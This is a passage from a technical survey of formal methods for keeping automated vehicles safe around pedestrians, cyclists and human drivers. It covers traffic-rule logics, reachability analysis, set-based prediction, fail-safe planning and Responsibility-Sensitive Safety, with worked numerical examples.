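Read literally, the three conditions in the 2022 automaton would let the AV turn towards a cyclist while a pedestrian is crossing behind her. With ru(c) added, the AV waits for M to leave, so the stretch is free and the pedestrian check works.

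The pedestrian check has another gap, which ru(c) does not close. The AV's reservation includes its braking distance, and pa(E) requires free road between the reservation and the pedestrian. If she steps out closer than that, her dot is inside the reservation. The road between her and the AV is then reserved, not free, so pa(E) is false and this controller does not brake. The AV could not stop in time, but braking would reduce the speed of the impact. One could repair this by also accepting ⟨re(E) ⌢ ob(Ped)⟩, which is true when her dot lies within the reservation.

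### Representing people does not predict them

Even with these repairs, the model is no use for the human-driven car, H, which is 60 metres from the junction and travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. If H can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 16 metres to stop, so its reservation ends about 44 metres short of the junction. Its driver isn't signalling, because she is going straight on, and her car does not broadcast claims. The collision check is therefore false for H.

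Once the cyclist and the pedestrian have gone, all the checks pass and the AV turns. The model's snapshot is the same whether H's driver holds her speed and arrives just after the AV has cleared the lane, or accelerates and arrives too soon.

Automated cars deal with this problem among themselves by making claims in advance. People don't make such claims, and a flashing indicator or an outstretched arm is too unreliable to count as one.

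The reservation cannot replace a claim, because the AV needs the earliest time H could arrive if its driver doesn't want to stop, and braking distance only measures where H could stop if she does.

The model formally assigns each road user a future path, an endless sequence of lanes and crossing segments, and moves them along it as time passes. A designer can specify such a path for the cyclist, but no sensor can detect it, and she may not have decided where to go. USL-TR does not limit how far she can ride in the next second or prevent her from entering a segment that the AV has reserved.

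Schwammberger and Alves say they aim to formalise traffic rules and do not treat collision avoidance with pedestrians, which would require knowing at least the direction in which people are moving. The same limit applies to cyclists and drivers. Writing a person into a rule lets a designer specify what the AV must do when that person is at a certain place. Any guarantee about the next few seconds needs a further assumption, such as the person's maximum speed.

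### Human-driven cars as hazards

USL-TR took some of its ideas from earlier extensions of the motorway logic, which treated people as hazards. One extension allowed only a single stationary hazard, such as an accident, dense fog or a damaged road. Bischopink's 2018 master's thesis allowed several hazards and added moving ones, meaning human-driven cars. The switch operation comes from this thesis. Neither extension was designed for junctions, and neither includes cyclists or pedestrians as road users in their own right.

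According to Schwammberger and Alves, both works aim to show that a car receives a warning early enough and that nobody hits the hazard. This aim is closer to a safety guarantee than anything in USL-TR. But the warning passes from car to car, so it still depends on equipped vehicles. The human driver is only something for the others to avoid, and her car takes no part in the protocol.

### Rules without positions

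Alves, Dennis and Fisher write Rule 170 in temporal logic with a single symbol, RU, for every road user. Their version has no flag that could exclude a cyclist. It also has no positions, so another part of the system has to supply the fact that a road user is crossing. They built a software agent to represent the AV and formally verified its behaviour against three junction rules. This tests whether the agent obeys the rules when its facts are right, but not whether an AV could establish those facts at a real junction.

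Manas and colleagues call encoding an entire traffic code arduous and note that researchers often begin with a subset. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) instead went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code. They left out those that do not concern an automated car, split some of the others, and wrote the result as 313 rules in the programming language Prolog. The car sends the program its assessment of the scene and its planned actions, and the program returns a list of actions, each marked "must" or "should". In one timed example, this took about a thousandth of a second.

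This system represents other people only in the car's list of beliefs. One action the system returns is that the car must show consideration for others. Collenette and colleagues acknowledge that consideration is very difficult to define and leave its definition out of scope.

They tested the program in a simulated grid world with other cars, in three situations: a traffic light, overtaking and a right turn. One simulated driver followed all the advice. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", took only the actions marked "must". It obeyed the traffic light but pulled out in front of oncoming traffic on the right turn. The Highway Code uses "should" for much of the advice that protects other people at a junction, so an AV that treats such advice as optional can obey the law as written and still drive badly.

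### One set of rules for human and automated drivers

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) argue that human and automated drivers should follow the same code, partly out of fairness and partly so that people can understand what an AV is doing. They write junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into Prolog. Simulated vehicles query these rules before they act.

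The simulation contains automated cars, human-driven cars, ambulances and pedestrians. The human-driven cars have added delays and variations in their behaviour, and may exceed the speed limit. Pedestrians cross when they reach a road, checking only whether a car is immediately approaching. These models of people are crude, but the people can move, unlike the static objects in USL-TR. However, their behaviour is part of the simulator rather than the rules, as is the physical constraint that two vehicles cannot occupy the same space.

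Sartor and colleagues ran their vehicles on three roads with two junctions, one with a traffic light and one with stop signs. In their examples, a simulated camera recorded vehicles that passed a red light, and a second program then excused an ambulance but not an ordinary car. The examples show that the legal reasoning works on simple cases, but do not measure how often anyone would be hit.

A newer version of the system includes Rule 170. *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Sartor and Wyner, uses the wording in force since 2022, which also protects pedestrians waiting to cross. In Logical English, the rule is that a vehicle should give way to a pedestrian if the vehicle is at a junction and the pedestrian is crossing or waiting to cross. Almost anyone could read and check this, which is an advantage over the formulas of USL-TR.

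The Prolog translation, however, does not connect the pedestrian to the road that the vehicle is turning into. Read literally, it would require every vehicle at a junction to give way whenever a person is crossing any road. It also omits the requirement that the person be a pedestrian, so a cyclist waiting to cross would count too. Both errors make the AV more cautious, and in practice the car would presumably supply facts only about people nearby. Whether someone is "waiting to cross" again depends on their intention, and Sartor and Wyner assume that the facts from the sensors are correct.

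The newer system also lets a vehicle break some rules for a reason such as an emergency. It is not supposed to break a rule if it detects another road user it might hit as a result. Sartor and Wyner describe this part as a proof of concept. The system can run in two simulators, but they leave measuring its performance to future work.

### A logic with assumptions about movement

*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, March 2026) comes closer to limiting what other road users do next. It divides the road into a grid of cells and time into steps. Its formulas can name a vehicle, store its current position and compare that with its position one step later. The examples include the AV, other vehicles and fixed road hazards, but no cyclists or pedestrians.

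A user of this logic can assume a set of allowed moves for each vehicle. In the car-following example, the vehicle in front either stays in its cell or moves one cell forward at each step. The AV moves forward if the cell ahead is empty and otherwise stays in its cell. A program searches for sequences of traffic that satisfy both the assumptions and the formula. Finding one shows that a safe sequence exists under these assumptions. To show that every allowed move is safe, the user would have to search for sequences that end in a collision and find none.

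Tulcan and colleagues compared three versions of the search on seven test cases, including overtaking, joining a platoon and crossing a junction where one road has priority. The version that relies most on assumptions about movement was usually the fastest on the larger problems. On a single lane of 18 cells, it finished the car-following case in about 20 seconds, while the other two exceeded the ten-minute limit. They intend the search for planning and generating test cases in advance, not for use in a moving car.

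The search is fast because it gives other road users few options. On a grid of 5 by 3 cells, a vehicle with two allowed moves can continue in at most 16 ways over four steps. If it could jump to any cell at each step, there would be 50,625 ways. A pedestrian who could stand still or step in any of four directions would have at most 625, so the logic could include her with a moderate amount of computation. Justifying the list of moves would be harder, because the search ignores anything she does that is not on it.

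## How can a vehicle stay safe around someone whose next move it cannot control?

The 2011 motorway proof and its successors show that there is a set of controllers, one for each car, that together prevent collisions. That is no help with a pedestrian, because nobody can install a controller in her. Engineers then have to prove a different claim: that one controller, the AV's own, prevents a collision whatever she does within stated limits. If c is a controller and b is the behaviour of everyone else, the two claims are:

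- Automated traffic: ∃ c₁, c₂, …, cₙ : no collision
- Mixed traffic: ∃ c_ego ∀ b ∈ B : no collision

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". B contains the behaviours the designer allows for, such as moving in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.

The order of the two symbols matters. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the middle of a wide road. Whichever way she steps, the AV can safely pass on the other side, but if it has to pick a side before she moves, neither choice is safe. It can still slow down and wait to see which way she goes, because a controller is a rule for reacting rather than a fixed path. The proof has to show that the AV always reacts in time.

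### A game against an unknown opponent

One can treat this as a game in which the AV tries to avoid a collision and an opponent tries to cause one. Pedestrians don't want to be hit, but the assumption is useful because an AV that can avoid hitting such an opponent can also avoid hitting someone who is drunk, distracted or in a hurry, as long as that person stays within the limits on movement assumed for the opponent.

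Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for solving such games. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, use it to compare several definitions of safety. The method finds a function V that satisfies

∂V/∂t + min{0, max_{u_A} min_{u_B} ∇V · f(z, u_A, u_B)} = 0, with V(z, 0) = ℓ(z)

The state z holds the positions, headings and speeds of both players, and ℓ(z) is the distance between them, which is negative if they overlap. The function f describes how the state changes when the AV applies control u_A and the opponent applies u_B. The AV picks the control that raises V the most, and the opponent, knowing that choice, replies with the one that lowers V the most. Letting the opponent move second makes the result more cautious.

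V is the closest the AV and the other road user will come within a given time if the AV does its best to avoid a collision and the other does its best to cause one. The inner "min" with zero makes a collision count even if the two separate afterwards. Where V is negative, the other road user can force a collision, so the AV must never enter such a state.

The calculation is large even for two cars. Leung and colleagues need five numbers to describe the cars' state, and a computer that tried 50 values of each would have to cover 312.5 million combinations. Every further road user adds more numbers, so a junction with a driver, a cyclist and a pedestrian quickly becomes too large for this approach.

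A simpler test is to compute everywhere the AV and the other road user could go, and call the situation unsafe if the two regions overlap. Leung and colleagues show that this corresponds to a game in which both players try to collide. The test is far too cautious for ordinary roads, since any two cars that pass each other could swerve into each other. Set-based prediction is less extreme because it fixes the AV's plan and lets only the other road users move freely.

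### Every place a person could be

A reachable set contains all the places a road user could be at a given time, under stated limits on speed and acceleration. Most of the work described here on reachable sets comes from Matthias Althoff and his colleagues, mainly at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes an early version that ran on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

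If a pedestrian keeps her present velocity v, then after t seconds she will be at s + vt, where s is her position now. An acceleration of at most a can move her up to ½at² from that point, in any direction, so her reachable set is a disc of that radius. If a is 0.6 metres per second squared, the radius is 0.3 metres after one second and 1.2 metres after two. The software then enlarges the disc to allow for the width of her body and for sensor errors.

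A limit on her speed gives another region, and she must be in both. The software can compute each region separately and keep the overlap. Each region may be larger than necessary but never smaller, so that the overlap contains every place she could be. The software computes these regions for whole intervals of time, because checking only separate instants could miss a collision between them. The AV's plan is safe if, in every interval, the space it will occupy doesn't overlap the region anyone else could occupy.

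*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) gives default limits for several kinds of road user. The last row of the table applies these limits to three typical starting speeds, ignoring body size and assuming a 50 km/h speed limit.

| | Car at 50 km/h | Cyclist at 18 km/h | Pedestrian at 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest acceleration or braking | 8 m/s², less acceleration at higher speeds | 3.5 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
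| Highest speed | 120% of the speed limit | 12 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Turning | Has a smallest turning circle | Has a smaller turning circle | Can turn on the spot |
| Lanes | Stays on the road, never in an oncoming lane | Stays in lanes open to bicycles | Stays on pavements and crossings, in either direction |
| Distance ahead after 2 seconds | 12 to 32 m | 4 to 17 m | 1 to 4 m, and up to 2 m to either side |

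The human-driven car has the longest set of reachable positions, but that set is a strip along the road, so an AV waiting at a junction can stay out of it. For example, an AV may need four seconds to turn across the lane of a car that is 60 metres away and travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. Under these limits, the car could arrive after about 3.7 seconds, so the AV must wait. If the car were 66 metres away, the AV could go.

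A pedestrian's set is small, but it spreads in every direction and often starts within a metre or two of the AV's path. Cyclists cover ground almost like a car, but often appear outside the lanes where the map permits them. Koschi and Althoff tested their software on public roads near Munich, and in 31% of its predictions for cyclists it had to drop the assumption that the cyclist was in a permitted lane, compared with about 2% for motor vehicles. They attribute most such failures to sensor errors and gaps in the map. In one case, the map had no lane for a cyclist riding right next to the AV, so the software could use only the limit on acceleration, and the cyclist's set spread over the road.

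### Stopping before contact

An AV cannot prevent other people from running into it, so a more modest aim is passive safety, which requires the AV to have stopped before any contact.

Suppose an AV is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour), takes 0.5 seconds to start braking and then slows at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 5 metres before the brakes act and 8.3 metres while braking, so it needs 13.3 metres and 2.2 seconds to stop. In that time, a pedestrian moving at 2 metres per second covers 4.3 metres. At half the speed, the AV needs 4.6 metres and 1.3 seconds to stop, and the pedestrian covers 2.7 metres.

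Now let the AV drive along a street with people standing all along the kerb. If the nearest person is d metres from the AV's path, she can reach it in d/2 seconds. An AV travelling at speed v needs 0.5 + v/6 seconds to stop, so passive safety requires

0.5 + v/6 ≤ d/2, which gives v ≤ 3d − 3

The AV may travel at 6 metres per second when the people are 3 metres from its path, and at 3 metres per second when they are 2 metres away. At 1 metre, an ordinary distance on a city street, it must not move.

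Slowing down helps even when it cannot guarantee safety. If people stand 1 metre from the AV's path and the AV is travelling at 10 metres per second, anyone between 5 and 13.3 metres ahead could step in front of it before it stops. Someone closer could only walk into its side. At 5 metres per second, that stretch runs from 2.5 to 4.6 metres, a quarter of the length, so there are fewer people in it, and the AV would hit any of them at a lower speed.

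The formula assumes that a person standing still can reach 2 metres per second instantly, which is impossible. The next table keeps that top speed but limits her acceleration. It gives the highest speed, in kilometres an hour, at which the AV could still stop before she reached its path.

| How quickly she can speed up | 1 m away | 2 m away | 3 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 0 | 11 | 22 |
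| 2 m/s² | 11 | 22 | 32 |
| 1 m/s² | 20 | 32 | 43 |
| 0.6 m/s² | 29 | 45 | 58 |

The assumed limit on how quickly pedestrians accelerate therefore determines whether the AV crawls past a crowded kerb or drives almost normally. The three finite limits all come from published work. Koschi and Althoff use 1 metre per second squared by default, but 2 for a test in a car park. Koschi, Pek and colleagues use 0.6 in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*.

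The evidence for the lowest limit, 0.6, is weaker than it looks. Koschi and colleagues tested it on 11 pedestrians recorded from a moving car and 389 from a street scene in Zurich, and every recorded movement fell inside the predicted sets. But the limit was based on the Zurich recordings, so the larger test was not independent. They also say the test covered only pedestrians who were walking.

On the roads near Munich, the limits failed more often. Koschi and Althoff report that about 7% of predictions for pedestrians involved an acceleration above 1 metre per second squared, and about 6% involved a speed above 2 metres per second. The highest speed, including a margin that the software adds, was 6.8 metres per second, a fast run. They attribute most of the violations to poor measurements or an incomplete map, and say the average was only slightly above the limit. "Slightly" seems generous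 for pedestrians, whose average corrected speed was 3.4 metres per second. The AV still has to react to the measurement it has, and the software raises the limit for that person as soon as she exceeds it.

The car-park test used passive safety directly. A BMW followed a fixed path at 2 metres per second under a planner that ignored pedestrians. The software added a braking manoeuvre to each piece of the path and checked it against the set of positions that a pedestrian standing in the way could occupy. When the software could not verify the next piece, the car carried out the braking manoeuvre it had already checked and stopped in front of him. It drove on after he walked away. The low speed made this an easy test, but the car did brake by itself.

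Stopping is not always enough to keep everyone safe. A car that stops halfway across a junction may block an ambulance or be hit from the side, so where it stops matters too. A cyclist riding close behind may also hit an AV that brakes hard for a pedestrian.

### A fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve

An AV that always planned for the worst case would drive very badly. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* therefore lets the AV follow a comfortable plan only while it has a safe way out. In each planning cycle, the software does the following:

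1. It makes a comfortable plan, which assumes that other people will do what they are most likely to do.
2. It computes the reachable sets of everyone nearby.
3. It finds the last point on the plan from which the AV could still escape, and attaches a fail-safe manoeuvre there. The manoeuvre avoids all the sets and ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
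4. If this succeeds, the AV adopts the new plan. If not, it keeps the previous one, including the fail-safe manoeuvre at its end.

The manoeuvre may be to brake, or to swerve into another lane and then brake. The AV never carries out this manoeuvre if the comfortable plan works, because each cycle replaces the manoeuvre with a later one.

The proof is again by induction. The AV starts at rest, which is safe. If it has a verified plan in one cycle, then in the next it either finds another or continues with the one it has, so it always has a safe plan. The 2011 proof required every car to check its own lane changes, whereas this one requires only the AV to do any checking, as long as other people stay inside their sets. If someone leaves her set, the fail-safe manoeuvre may pass through the place where she now is.

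Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW. In one, they gave the car a malicious planner, which chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car accelerated towards a foam dummy of a car, and the safety software stopped it just in front. In another, a foam figure represented a pedestrian entering the lane at 1.5 metres per second as the car approached at about 12. The software supplied the pedestrian's movement, timed so that the car would have to swerve. The car moved into the next lane, passed the figure and stopped. The car remained safe in all 127 experiments, which shows that a real car can carry out these manoeuvres, but not how often real people stay within the range of movement the software predicts for them.

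Human drivers covered a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times in afternoon traffic in March 2019, and Pek and Althoff later used the recordings to check whether the software would have intervened. On the drive where it would have intervened most often, the software made 6,157 checks. It found a fail-safe manoeuvre in 98.36% of them and would have intervened in the other 101.

Nearly half of those 101 interventions were justified. In most of these, the driver was too close to the car in front, and in a few a pedestrian had suddenly entered the road. The other 54, or 0.87% of all checks, were unnecessary, mainly because the software did not have the right-of-way rules and so predicted that oncoming drivers would turn across the car's path. The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. A passenger might not mind that once, but would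 probably notice 54 interventions in a drive of about 23 minutes, even if many belonged to the same few situations.

Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published a study of this approach in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) explains that the software looks three to six seconds ahead and lets the AV take only routes that are free of foreseeable collisions and have an emergency manoeuvre. The researchers tested it in a virtual environment built from recordings of drives in Munich. Althoff reported that, in these simulations, the software prevented accidents without making the driving worse. The software's calculation covers only people who obey the traffic rules.

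### Using traffic rules to make the set smaller

If only limits on movement are considered, the set of positions a pedestrian could reach includes part of the road whenever she stands near the kerb. Koschi and colleagues remove that part by assuming that she obeys the law, as set out in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. At first, her set contains only pavements and the crossings she is entitled to use at that moment. She may use a crossing if, for example, she has a green light or the AV is turning at a junction without lights. The pedestrian at the side road in the earlier example may therefore cross, and the AV has to allow for it.

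Elsewhere, the set of positions the software predicts a pedestrian could reach ends at the kerb. The software sets this limit by making four assumptions about how she will behave, and it drops each one separately when she breaks it or can no longer keep to it.

- **She waits for her turn.** If she enters a crossing against a red light, the software adds the crossings she isn't entitled to use.
- **She stays off the road.** If she steps onto it, the software first adds a strip 1 metre wide along the edge, for people who walk in the road because there is no pavement.
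- **She can stop in time.** If she is walking too fast to stop at the kerb, the software adds the area she needs to come to a halt.
- **She doesn't cross between crossings.** If she has gone too far for the other explanations, the software adds a corridor 2 metres wide straight across the road.

In one recorded case, a pedestrian had just stepped onto the road at 1.4 metres per second, and the software predicted that she would stay near the edge. Half a second later, after she had taken another step and sped up slightly, the software predicted that she would cross.

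The assumption about stopping is the most useful, because it can fail before she reaches the road. Koschi and colleagues assume that she slows at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared. At 1.4 metres per second she then needs 1.6 metres to stop, so if she is still walking at that speed when she is closer than that to the road, the software predicts that she will enter it, more than a second before she gets there. Most people can stop much faster, so many of these warnings will be false. The low limit keeps her set small when she is standing still, but it also makes the AV predict that she will step into the road when she is only walking briskly towards the kerb.

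The guarantee doesn't cover a person who steps into the road without warning. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb as the AV approaches at 10 metres per second. The set of positions predicted for her ends at the kerb, so the AV's plan passes the check and the AV doesn't slow down. She then steps into its path when it is 10 metres away. The AV needs 13.3 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 23 kilometres an hour. Koschi and Althoff aim for what they call legal safety, which means that the AV doesn't cause an accident. They leave unavoidable collisions to a separate system that reduces their severity.

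A slightly lower speed can make up for a late warning. Koschi and colleagues simulated an AV approaching a crossing at 13.8 metres per second when a pedestrian entered it against a red light. At that speed, the AV could avoid her only by swerving into the next lane, which might have been occupied. At 12.5 metres per second, less than 5 kilometres an hour slower, it could also avoid her by braking.

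### People the sensors cannot detect

A parked van can hide a pedestrian completely, and an autonomous vehicle cannot compute the set of positions someone could reach if it hasn't detected them. Koschi and Althoff solve this by assuming that somebody is there. They place a phantom road user wherever a lane or pavement crosses the edge of the area in which the sensors would detect everyone.

A phantom, meaning a road user who might be hidden from the AV's sensors, has no known speed, so the set of positions it could reach must cover every speed allowed for a road user of that kind. A phantom pedestrian may be walking in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. A phantom car moves along its lane, and a stationary vehicle may be hidden in a lane directly ahead of the AV. The software ignores phantoms that could not affect the AV's route. In one simulated junction, where the sensors reached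 33 metres and other vehicles blocked part of the view, the software created three phantom cars, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles.

Hidden pedestrians are harder to allow for than visible ones. If the AV detects someone standing still, she needs time to speed up, so the lower rows of the speed table apply. Someone behind a van may already be walking at full speed, so the top row applies. If she could emerge 1 metre from the AV's path, no speed above zero is passively safe. Moving further from the van then helps more than braking, because each extra metre lets the AV travel 11 kilometres an hour faster.

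Whether the software considers a pedestrian hidden behind a van depends on the map and the rules. It assumes that phantom pedestrians come from mapped pavements and crossings, and a designer has to add other sources, such as doorways. If the rules assume that she stays on the pavement, the AV may still pass the van at normal speed. Such a rule leaves out a child who runs out between two parked cars. The drives near Munich did not test this case because the software, which created more than 200,000 phantoms, used a fixed rectangular field of view and did not work out what parked vehicles were hiding.

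### The cost of larger sets

Each assumption the designer drops makes the guarantee cover more behaviour. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, which describes a publicly available tool for computing these sets, notes that dropping an assumption enlarges the space that others might occupy and shrinks the area in which the AV can drive. In a dense crowd, the sets may cover every path, forcing the AV to stop. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

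Looking further ahead has the same effect. A pedestrian who is standing still and can accelerate at 0.6 metres per second squared can move up to 0.3 metres in one second and 2.7 metres in three, so the area of her set grows 81-fold. A longer horizon would give the AV more time to react, but the set soon covers the road.

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses reachable sets to check a large language model's driving decisions. The model proposes a ranked list of actions, such as "slow down and stay in this lane". Starting with the top-ranked action, the software computes every state the AV could reach while carrying it out and avoiding other road users. If no such state remains at some point in time, the action is unsafe and the software tries the next. If every proposal fails, the AV carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

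In one test, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to "drive faster" as the car approached a junction. The software rejected the model's first two suggestions, which both involved moving into the right-hand lane, because of the car ahead. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, passed even when the other vehicles could make any allowed move. It failed once the software also had to obey three German traffic rules, which include keeping a safe distance and not braking sharply without a reason. The car was already going too fast to satisfy both of those, so the software planned a stop.

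Across 800 recorded urban situations, at least one of the model's top three suggestions was safe in 99.8% of cases on average. Lin and colleagues checked the suggestions against the paths that other vehicles had actually taken, so the figure doesn't show that the actions were safe against everything those drivers could have done. For their driving simulations they did use full reachable sets, but looked only 1.6 seconds ahead, compared with 3 seconds when they predicted the most likely movement. They don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that the sets grow the further ahead they extend.

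A vehicle can also limit these drawbacks by expecting cooperation without depending on it. In *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018) point out that planners often treat other road users as obstacles that will not react to the AV. An earlier planner of this kind sometimes drove like a learner. Their own planner assumes that a human driver may make room and checks whether this happens, while a separate safety planner covers the case in which it doesn't. They tested it only in simulation.

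A designer can also give up the guarantee and work with probabilities. The system in Tolksdorf (2026) estimates the risk of each possible manoeuvre from uncertain predictions of where a pedestrian will go, and picks the least risky one. In real-world tests, its emergency steering could avoid some collisions that braking alone could not. Such a system can drive past a crowded kerb without treating every person there as about to step out. But it will sometimes accept a small chance that one of them does, and its safety depends on how accurately it estimates that chance.

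## Which human behaviour may the vehicle assume will not happen?

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If their drivers all close in at once, the middle car cannot avoid a collision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use this example to show that absolute safety is impossible. An AV could avoid the situation only by keeping off roads with more than two lanes, which they compare to staying in the car park.

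An AV has to assume that people will not do some things they physically could. Reachable sets also depend on such assumptions, for example that a pedestrian moves no faster than 2 metres per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, base their assumptions on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Nobody could drive while allowing for everything others might do, so drivers allow for the worst they can reasonably expect.

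Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is their mathematical version of this duty. It starts from five rules:

1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

### The safe distance

For the first rule, the AV has to leave a gap that is long enough in the worst case. The condition is the one that Loos and colleagues use for a following car, rearranged to give the gap:

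d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. a is the rear car's highest acceleration, b is the braking it is guaranteed to achieve, and B is the hardest braking it assumes for the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 1 second, and a = 2 and b = 4 metres per second squared. During the response time, the AV covers 16 metres and speeds up to 17 metres per second. It then needs another 36.1 metres to stop, for a total of 52.1 metres. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it travels at least 14.1 metres before it stops, so the gap must be at least 38.1 metres.

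If the designer assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the required gap shrinks to 33.4 metres. With no limit on braking, it is 52.1 metres, because the AV has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. The response time matters even more. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) quotes an example response time of 0.3 seconds, which would reduce the gap from 38.1 metres to 21.

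### The proper response and the proof

The situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than d_min, and the moment it becomes dangerous is called the danger threshold. From then on, the AV must make a proper response. During the response time, it may take any action that keeps its acceleration at or below a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must not set off until the gap is safe. The driver ahead must also not brake harder than B.

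Suppose the AV is 40 metres behind a car that begins to slow at 1 metre per second squared. The gap becomes too short after about 0.9 seconds. If it is still too short a second later, the AV has to brake at 4 metres per second squared, although the driver ahead is only slowing gently. A sensible planner would slow the AV earlier to avoid braking this hard.

The proof is by induction on time. The AV begins in a situation that is not dangerous. If it never reaches a danger threshold, there is no collision, because two cars have to be too close before they can touch. If it does reach one, the gap at that moment is just long enough for the worst case, so the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the AV has stopped. The same argument applies to the next danger threshold.

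The AV runs this check separately for each vehicle around it. Each check gives an upper limit on the AV's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. No proper response requires a car to speed up, so the limits can't conflict the way the signals do in Loos and colleagues' lane-change example. The drawback is that the basic rules give the AV no duty to avoid being hit from behind.

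### If the driver ahead brakes harder than assumed

Suppose the designer assumes that the driver ahead will never brake harder than 6 m/s², so the AV follows at 33.4 metres. If she brakes at 8 m/s² for a dog, her car stops in 14.1 metres, which leaves the AV 47.4 metres to stop. In the worst case the AV needs 52.1 metres, and it hits her car at about 22 km/h.

The proof no longer applies, but the AV won't necessarily crash. If it merely holds its speed during the response time, it needs 43.1 metres and stops about 4 metres short. It can also brake harder than the proof assumes.

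A larger violation uses up this margin. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, an AV following at 38.1 metres would have to hold its speed and then brake at nearly 5 metres per second squared to avoid it. No finite value of B covers this case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that setting B high makes the model more realistic but makes the AV drive very defensively. They want regulators to choose the value because it determines what drivers may assume about each other.

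### Side by side and at junctions

Two vehicles are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. The safe sideways distance allows for both to accelerate towards each other during the response time and then straighten up. If each accelerates sideways at 1 metre per second squared for one second, then slows its sideways movement at the same rate until it stops, they need 2 metres between them, plus a small margin. Two cars 1.8 metres wide, each in the centre of adjacent 3.5-metre lanes, are only 1.7 metres apart. For an AV to drive normally in traffic, its designer has to assume that neighbouring vehicles swerve more gently than this or respond more quickly.

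At a junction, an AV with priority may drive normally as long as anyone without priority could still stop before entering its path. But it must still avoid a collision if it can. For example, if a car is stuck in the junction when the AV's light turns green, the AV must brake if it has room. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, found a gap in these rules when they translated RSS into a logic of obligations. RSS forbids taking the right of way but does not require that anyone be given it, so traffic could come to a standstill. They add a duty on the whole group of road users to let someone go.

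Under RSS, a vehicle without priority may enter if the driver with priority can stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues regard this as crucial in dense traffic, but the AV then relies on someone else to brake. In the earlier example, an AV needs four seconds to turn across the path of a human-driven car that is 60 metres away and travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. With the values of ρ, a and b used above, the driver could stop within about 46 metres, so RSS would allow the turn. An AV that used Koschi and Althoff's reachable sets would wait unless the car was at least 66 metres away.

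RSS would even allow the turn with the car only 47 metres away. At a steady speed, the car would arrive after 3.4 seconds, while the AV was still in the car's lane. A collision would then depend on whether the driver was paying attention.

### Pedestrians and places without lanes

The ordinary rules still apply in places that have no marked lanes but do have clear routes, such as the wide roundabout around the Arc de Triomphe. In places without routes, such as car parks, RSS considers all the paths that two vehicles could follow. It assumes that each driver changes speed and steering only within limits. It also assumes that in an emergency a driver may vary the steering during the response time but then brakes along a roughly circular arc. The distance between the vehicles is safe if they could avoid a collision by both braking, or by one braking while the other drives on.

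RSS treats pedestrians much the same way, except that they don't move in arcs. It limits how quickly a pedestrian can change direction and assumes that in an emergency she continues in a straight line after her response time. If she is standing still, she may set off in any direction.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian standing in a residential street, where she has priority. They assume that she has a response time of half a second and that she accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. She can then move 25 centimetres before she begins to stop and another 25 while stopping, so the AV has to be able to stay outside a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres around her.

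The circle is so small because the model assumes that she will notice the danger and stop. If the AV's possible paths all stay outside it, this rule sets no limit on the AV's speed. Passive safety requires the AV to have stopped before any contact. It allowed only about 11 kilometres an hour past someone 1 metre away with the same acceleration, because it assumed that she might keep going. The difference matters greatly for a child chasing a ball, who might not notice the AV and stop.

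For a pedestrian running at 10 kilometres an hour, the paper gives a distance of about 15 metres. The stated values produce only about 5 metres, so the 15 must come from another assumption or be a mistake. If she runs into an AV that was further from her than this distance when it entered her path, she is responsible under RSS.

The AV has priority over pedestrians on a main road, or at a crossing where they have a red light, so it may drive at normal speed and assume they will stay on the pavement. If a pedestrian steps out while the AV still has room to stop, it must brake. The AV is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out too late for it to stop.

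### People the AV cannot detect

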